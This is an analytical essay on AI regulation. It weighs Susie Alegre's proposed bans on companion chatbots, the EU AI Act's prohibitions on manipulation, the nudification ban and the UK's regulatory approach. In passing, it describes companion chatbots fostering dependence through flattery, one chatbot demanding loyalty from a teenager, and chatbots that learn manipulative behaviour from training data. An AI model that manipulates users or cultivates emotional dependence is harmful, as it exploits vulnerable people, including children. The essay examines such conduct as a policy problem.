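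Existing law has done more than Alegre may have expected. In autumn 2025, facing lawsuits and an FTC inquiry, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This is roughly the narrower ban that Alegre floated, but it applies to only one company. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor, in a case that Bernstein says was decided on defective design. Alegre had also stressed liability, especially criminal liability, on Policy Prompt three months before she proposed the ban, as a way to make developers and sellers think about what might go wrong.

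### What a ban would take away

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, opposes even bans limited to children. In *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), it argues that companions offer support at any hour, a place to practise social skills and a safe way to explore parts of one's personality. It cites a survey in which 72% of young people had tried one and most saw it as a tool, not a friend. Alegre thinks nobody needs an AI friend. The survey suggests that most young people would lose little if chatbots were no longer presented as friends, but that the minority who treat them as friends, the people Alegre most wants to protect, would lose a lot.

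ITIF claims these benefits for "safe" companions but offers little evidence of how large they are. Bernstein cites a study of ChatGPT users that found some advantages in moderate use, but more loneliness and lower well-being with heavy use over time. Participants largely chose how long to use the chatbot, so the lonelier ones may have chosen to use it more.

ITIF also objects that a ban for children would force every adult to prove their age, with some loss of privacy. In *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, it adds that children would get round the ban by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location, or their parents' details. Alegre's full ban largely avoids both objections, because a product that nobody may sell needs no age check, but it overrides the choices of adults.

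### A recall instead of a ban

Bernstein supports keeping companion AI from children but would call it a recall. Governments treat drugs and medical devices this way. A company must show that its product is safe before selling it, and the authorities can recall it if it proves dangerous. She divides the harm from companion AI into three layers. First, chatbots say dangerous things because they lack guardrails. Second, companies design them to create attachment, using flattery and a human manner. Third, children who rely on them may fail to learn how to get on with other people, and adults may forget how. Guardrails deal only with the first layer, so here she and Alegre agree.

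Unlike a ban, a recall would let a company return to the market once it had removed the features that foster dependence and shown that its chatbot does not disrupt children's social development. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the data, and leaves room for the benefits ITIF describes. But it is hard to see how a company could show before launch that its chatbot will not stunt teenagers' social skills, which take years to develop. If regulators insisted on that standard, the recall would in effect be a ban. Alegre would presumably not object, since she thinks a companion chatbot is unacceptable, however it is redesigned, as long as it offers a pretend relationship.

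### California and Italy

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots without banning them. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind them every three hours to take a break and protect them from sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal costs, which helps with the access-to-justice problem that Alegre emphasises. The rest of the law consists mostly of the guardrails she distrusts. Washington State came closer to addressing her concern in March 2026, with a law that Bernstein lists among those prohibiting manipulative engagement features.

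In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority used general privacy law to order Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It fined the company €5 million in 2025 because Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using the data, had explained its data use poorly to users and had no way of checking their ages. Alegre cites the Italian action as a challenge to companion AI, and it shows that a regulator can act quickly without a new statute. But the faults that led to the fine all concern the handling of data, so a company that corrected them could go on selling companion AI to Italian adults.

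### Which chatbots would a ban cover?

Alegre would ban AI "designed to replace human emotional relationships", so the ban would depend on the maker's purpose. It would cover Replika, but a more cautious company could avoid it by saying that its product supplements friendship, or by selling a general assistant that will play a girlfriend if asked. The ban would not cover the Bing chatbot in her own article or ChatGPT, although the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life, is suing OpenAI over his death.

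SB 243 instead defines companion chatbots by what they can do: give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It makes exceptions for systems such as customer-service bots, but many general-purpose chatbots arguably fit the definition. That breadth is tolerable in a law that requires notices and a suicide protocol, but a ban with the same definition could take away the assistant people use for homework or tax returns. ITIF objects to similar breadth in the CHAT Act, a bill in Congress that it says would cover ChatGPT, Claude and even Siri. Bernstein replies that companion features are now built into general products, so a law that ignored those products would miss much of the problem.

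Legislators could also prohibit particular features. A New York bill that Bernstein describes would keep children from chatbots that make emotional appeals or remember personal information. Companies would know what to remove, and the rule would apply to general assistants without banning them. Prohibiting memory is a poor choice, since an AI maths tutor needs to remember what its pupil finds hard. Prohibiting emotional appeals is better, and would have covered the demand for loyalty in Sewell Setzer's chats.

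Therapy is a harder case for a ban. Alegre objects to chatbots sold as therapists because they are unlicensed and tend to tell people what they want to hear. Bernstein leaves therapy out of her proposal. In 2025, Utah regulated mental-health chatbots rather than banning them. It required oversight by licensed professionals, which answers part of Alegre's objection.

### Autonomous weapons

A host of Policy Prompt told Alegre that her *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. She neither disputed this nor repeated the call. She described the weapons as "highly dangerous" and said an enforceable agreement would be hard to reach because some key countries would not join.

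Her usual advice, that a country should protect its own people whatever its neighbours do, works for a ban on companion AI but is not much use against autonomous weapons, because a British law would not stop an enemy from using them. A ban on these weapons would therefore need the kind of international agreement that she calls a distraction when people propose it for AI in general. In 1995 governments set a precedent for acting early when they agreed a protocol against blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war. The protocol covered one narrow type of weapon, so it is closer to the specific prohibitions she prefers than to a general AI treaty.

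### Sexual deepfakes

Alegre's call for a specific offence covering sexual deepfakes has met much less resistance. On Pondering AI she called the abuse a "tsunami" that undermines the dignity of women. Sharing such an image without consent has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024, and creating one has been a crime since February 2026. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made publishing such images a federal crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

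These offences avoid most of the difficulties of a companion AI ban. The image itself is the harm, so prosecutors don't have to trace its effect on anyone's state of mind, and it has no benefit to weigh against that harm. But the offences mainly target whoever makes or shares the image, who may be anonymous or abroad. The EU's new ban on "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear nude, also applies to suppliers, as Alegre's companion AI ban would.

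## The EU AI Act and the UK's light-touch approach

The nudification ban is the newest entry in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the list of AI practices that nobody may sell or use in the EU. The Act, a general statute on AI, has been in force since August 2024. The UK has no equivalent and leaves AI to its existing regulators. In *Susie Alegre on the Algorithmic Assault on Human Rights*, a Humanism Now podcast episode recorded in 2024, Alegre gave her view of the Act and said what she would do in Britain.

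### Four levels of risk

The Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels, with prohibited practices at the top. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives welfare benefits, are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The rules for chatbots and deepfakes mostly require disclosing the use of AI. Since 2 August 2026, users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act sets no specific requirements for most other systems.

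In 2024 Alegre said it was "anybody's guess" what the Act would mean in practice. She was especially doubtful about companies assessing their own products' risks to human rights, because a company without human-rights expertise probably can't recognise them. When some European professional men once assured her that digital ID was safe because it required the holder's consent, she asked them what consent would mean to a 13-year-old girl in an East African refugee camp whose dinner depended on giving it.

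The Act partly answers this criticism, because legislators wrote the list of high-risk uses themselves. But a company may still decide that its product is an exception, and companies carry out much of the later risk assessment. How well they do this will not be clear for some time. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, gave industry up to 16 extra months to comply, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

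### What counts as manipulation under Article 5

The Act's first two prohibitions concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone, and Article 5(1)(b) protects particular vulnerable groups. The European Commission explained both in February 2025 in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its web page *Prohibited practices*.

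To apply Article 5(1)(a), an authority must establish four things about an AI system:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal ones escape notice, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to see. Manipulative ones typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation, and they count even if the person notices them but cannot resist.
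- **Distortion of behaviour.** The technique aims to change what people do, or has that effect, to a substantial degree. The authority can act before anyone's behaviour has changed if the technique is capable of changing it.
- **Impaired decision.** The change comes about because people are much less able to make an informed choice, and so they do something they would not otherwise have done.
- **Significant harm.** The changed behaviour causes serious physical, psychological or financial harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to. A bruise is not enough, though small harms can add up if they are frequent or affect many people.

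Despite the word "purposefully", a chatbot can break the rule without any human intending the manipulation, for example if it learned manipulative behaviour from its training data.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, whatever technique they use. The vulnerability must result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The authority must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired decision, because these groups are already less able to protect themselves. The Commission says heavy debt may count as an economic situation, but loneliness does not, since anyone can be lonely.

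### The slimming advert again

The slimming advert shown to an unhappy 15-year-old probably uses a manipulative technique. It is very similar to one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, in which a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

Distortion and impaired decision are harder to prove. If she scrolls past the advert, it hasn't changed her behaviour. An authority would need evidence that adverts timed this way lead girls like her to buy slimming products they otherwise wouldn't, and the platform holds most of that evidence.

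An eating disorder is a significant harm, unlike wasting some pocket money. The Commission lists eating disorders among the harms that addictive systems can cause young people, so months of such adverts might qualify. The Commission accepts that companies are not responsible for outside causes they could not have foreseen. The company would argue that the girl was already unhappy, but it had inferred her mood and selected her because of it.

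Her age makes Article 5(1)(b) the easier route. The company could still argue that it exploited her low mood, which adults have too, rather than her youth. The provision might also cover the adult gambler at three in the morning if he were heavily in debt, but not merely because he was miserable.

The Digital Services Act deals with the girl's case much more simply, because nobody has to prove distortion or harm if the platform knows her age. This is a point in favour of the narrow, specific bans Alegre prefers.

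### Manipulation that does no harm

In their CIGI report, Alegre and Shull treat manipulation as a harm in itself. This view conflicts with the harm requirement in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, although they do not make the comparison.

The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the prohibition because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the users' health improves. If freedom of thought is absolute, a health benefit cannot justify bypassing someone's reason. Shaheed, the UN rapporteur, similarly wrote in 2021 that influence of this kind may impair freedom of thought even if most people think its purpose is good. Alegre and Shull might accept the chatbot if the smokers gave informed consent, but the Commission's example does not depend on consent.

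Article 5's general prohibition on manipulative AI might not cover Cambridge Analytica either. A voter who stays at home because of a manipulative advert suffers no obvious physical, psychological or financial harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series on the prohibitions by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that profiling for political targeting could affect citizens significantly without doing significant harm. The case against the company would be even weaker if its methods did not work, though Alegre considers their effectiveness irrelevant. The EU's newer rules on political advertising would, however, restrict such a campaign.

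Article 5 is also weaker than the European ban on subliminal television adverts, which applies whether or not they do any harm. EU consumer law does not require significant harm either, as the European Commission acknowledges. It prohibits misleading or aggressive commercial practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase. Regulators could therefore use it against much of the commercial manipulation that Article 5 does not cover, which fits Alegre's argument that existing law needs enforcing.

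Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Playing with the Brain* links Article 5(1)(a) to the absolute protection of thought in the European Convention on Human Rights. The article's "significant harm" threshold is hard to reconcile with that reading, as is the Commission's advice to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. The Commission gives that advice because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Alegre and Shull want a broad reading of freedom of thought. A court could partly adopt their approach, since it must interpret the Act in line with fundamental rights, but it could not ignore the harm threshold.

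### Too weak or too broad?

Some scholars think Article 5 protects people's minds too little. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* (2025), an article in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, proposes writing cognitive freedom into the law and auditing AI systems in real time. Audits would help in a case like the slimming advert, where the company has most of the evidence. *Europe’s AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, from the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University, argues more broadly that the EU's digital laws do not fully cover technology that gains access to how people think.

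Some argue that Article 5 reaches too far because it is vague. The Future of Privacy Forum finds some of its conditions highly subjective, and is unsure how authorities will apply the Commission's view that it covers influence on people's values and opinions. A developer who never meant to manipulate anyone could face an enormous fine, and so might remove useful features, such as a chatbot's attempts to persuade people to exercise. The Commission replies that incidental manipulation does not count if the company took appropriate precautions, but this is less reassuring for small companies than for those with large legal departments.

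The harm threshold is the main protection against this kind of overreach. If the EU removed it, as Alegre and Shull's view implies it should, the scope of the ban would depend almost entirely on the meaning of "manipulative", which they think needs an authoritative definition.

### Companion AI under the Act

In December 2024, Alegre wrote that the Act might already call companion AI into question, but she did not say which provision she had in mind. The Commission's guidelines, published two months later, partly support her. One of their examples of psychological harm is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which may lead to suicidal behaviour. But they place a companion that seems human and keeps users engaged outside the prohibition if serious harm and unhealthy dependency are unlikely. Alegre would ban both kinds of companion because she objects to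 the pretend relationship itself.

But Article 5 would be easier to use than the American lawsuits in one respect, because an EU authority needs to show only that serious harm is reasonably likely, not that a chatbot has caused it.

In May 2026 the European Commission reviewed the list of prohibited practices in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. It said that companion chatbots may fall under either of the prohibitions on manipulation and that it would monitor them closely. It also found that most self-help chatbots fit none of the high-risk categories, except for some that recognise emotions. An app that avoids the Article 5 prohibitions may therefore have to do little more under the Act than disclose that it is software, although data-protection law and the Digital Services Act may still apply.

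### Enforcement and the nudification ban

Alegre told Humanism Now that even the best rules in the world change nothing if nobody funds the regulator. The first two years of Article 5 suggest that member states also need to appoint regulators. Its prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and member states had until that August to designate authorities, but the European Commission reported in May 2026 that they were still doing so. Another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series found that, about a year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action. The Commission dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026, so the delay was partly due to the law's own timetable.

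The nudification ban should be easier to enforce. The Digital Omnibus added it to Article 5, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which prohibits AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A second provision prohibits systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban on intimate images has no harm threshold, so an authority has to look only at what the system produces and whether the person consented.

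Most member states that the Commission consulted in May 2025 saw no need to add to Article 5, yet the nudification ban became law 14 months later. Legislators can evidently write the simple kind of ban Alegre wants, at least when the abuse is this visible. But NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge the authorities, but the operators had known since July when the ban would begin.

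### Britain's light-touch approach

In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force of their own. The government rejected both a general AI statute and a new AI regulator. Ministers argued that rigid legislation could hold back innovation and soon be out of date.

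Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 was mainly about growth, and called for regulators to report each year on how they had enabled innovation. The government has preferred to legislate on particular problems, such as sexual deepfakes. In February 2026 it announced that it would bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, because some were not covered.

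Alegre did not comment directly on the light-touch approach in the Humanism Now interview, but she also wants to rely on existing law and is reluctant to create a new AI body. She differs on enforcement. The white paper's principles, which regulators were asked to apply, were unenforceable, whereas she wants a regulator to bring cases under binding statutes, the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act.

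### Her case for the EHRC

Alegre mainly recommends that Britain give the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) the powers and, above all, the money to take on AI cases. She prefers this to treating AI as a data problem for the ICO or a communications problem for Ofcom, the broadcasting and online-safety regulator. She is also wary of a new body full of people who are excited about AI but lack the EHRC's long experience of inequality and human-rights abuses.

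The case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier, shows what she has in mind. He lost access to the app in 2021 after its facial-recognition checks failed to match his photographs. He brought a discrimination claim with funding from the EHRC and a trade union, and Uber Eats settled in March 2024. The Equality Act already covered his complaint, and public funding helped with the legal costs that usually keep people out of court. But the case took years, and because it was settled, there was no ruling that other couriers could rely on.

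The EHRC can't support many cases like that. When it criticised the white paper in 2023, its budget had stayed at £17.1 million for years, and it warned that it would need more money to take on AI. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million, to be shared among regulators, to improve their AI expertise.

More funding would not solve everything, because the EHRC has weaker powers over human rights than over discrimination. It can investigate suspected discrimination and fund a victim's claim. Under the Human Rights Act, it can intervene in court or seek judicial review of a public body's decision, but it cannot fund an individual's claim that raises no equality issue. In 2018 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended giving it similar powers in both fields. Without that change, even a better-funded EHRC could not pay for a claim based on freedom of thought alone, though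 it could support another case like Manjang's.

Her recommendation also fits awkwardly with the two bans she proposes. Surveillance advertising and companion AI may manipulate everyone equally, which would not be discrimination. The ICO has the relevant powers over tracking and profiling, and Ofcom has them over many chatbots. The EHRC is much better placed to deal with biased recruitment software, which Alegre also raised in the interview.

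### Is existing law enough?

In July 2025, the Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI. It asked about privacy, discrimination and remedies, and whether the existing legal framework was adequate.

Police facial recognition is a good test because it raises all three issues and the Human Rights Act is strongest against public bodies such as the police. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, challenged its use by South Wales Police with the support of the campaign group Liberty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, finding that the rules breached the right to privacy by leaving officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had done less than equality law required to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

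The ruling is a very clear example of Alegre's point that existing law applies to new technology. But it did not produce a settled set of rules, and police forces expanded their use of the cameras under a mixture of general law and official guidance. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a specific legal framework for facial recognition.
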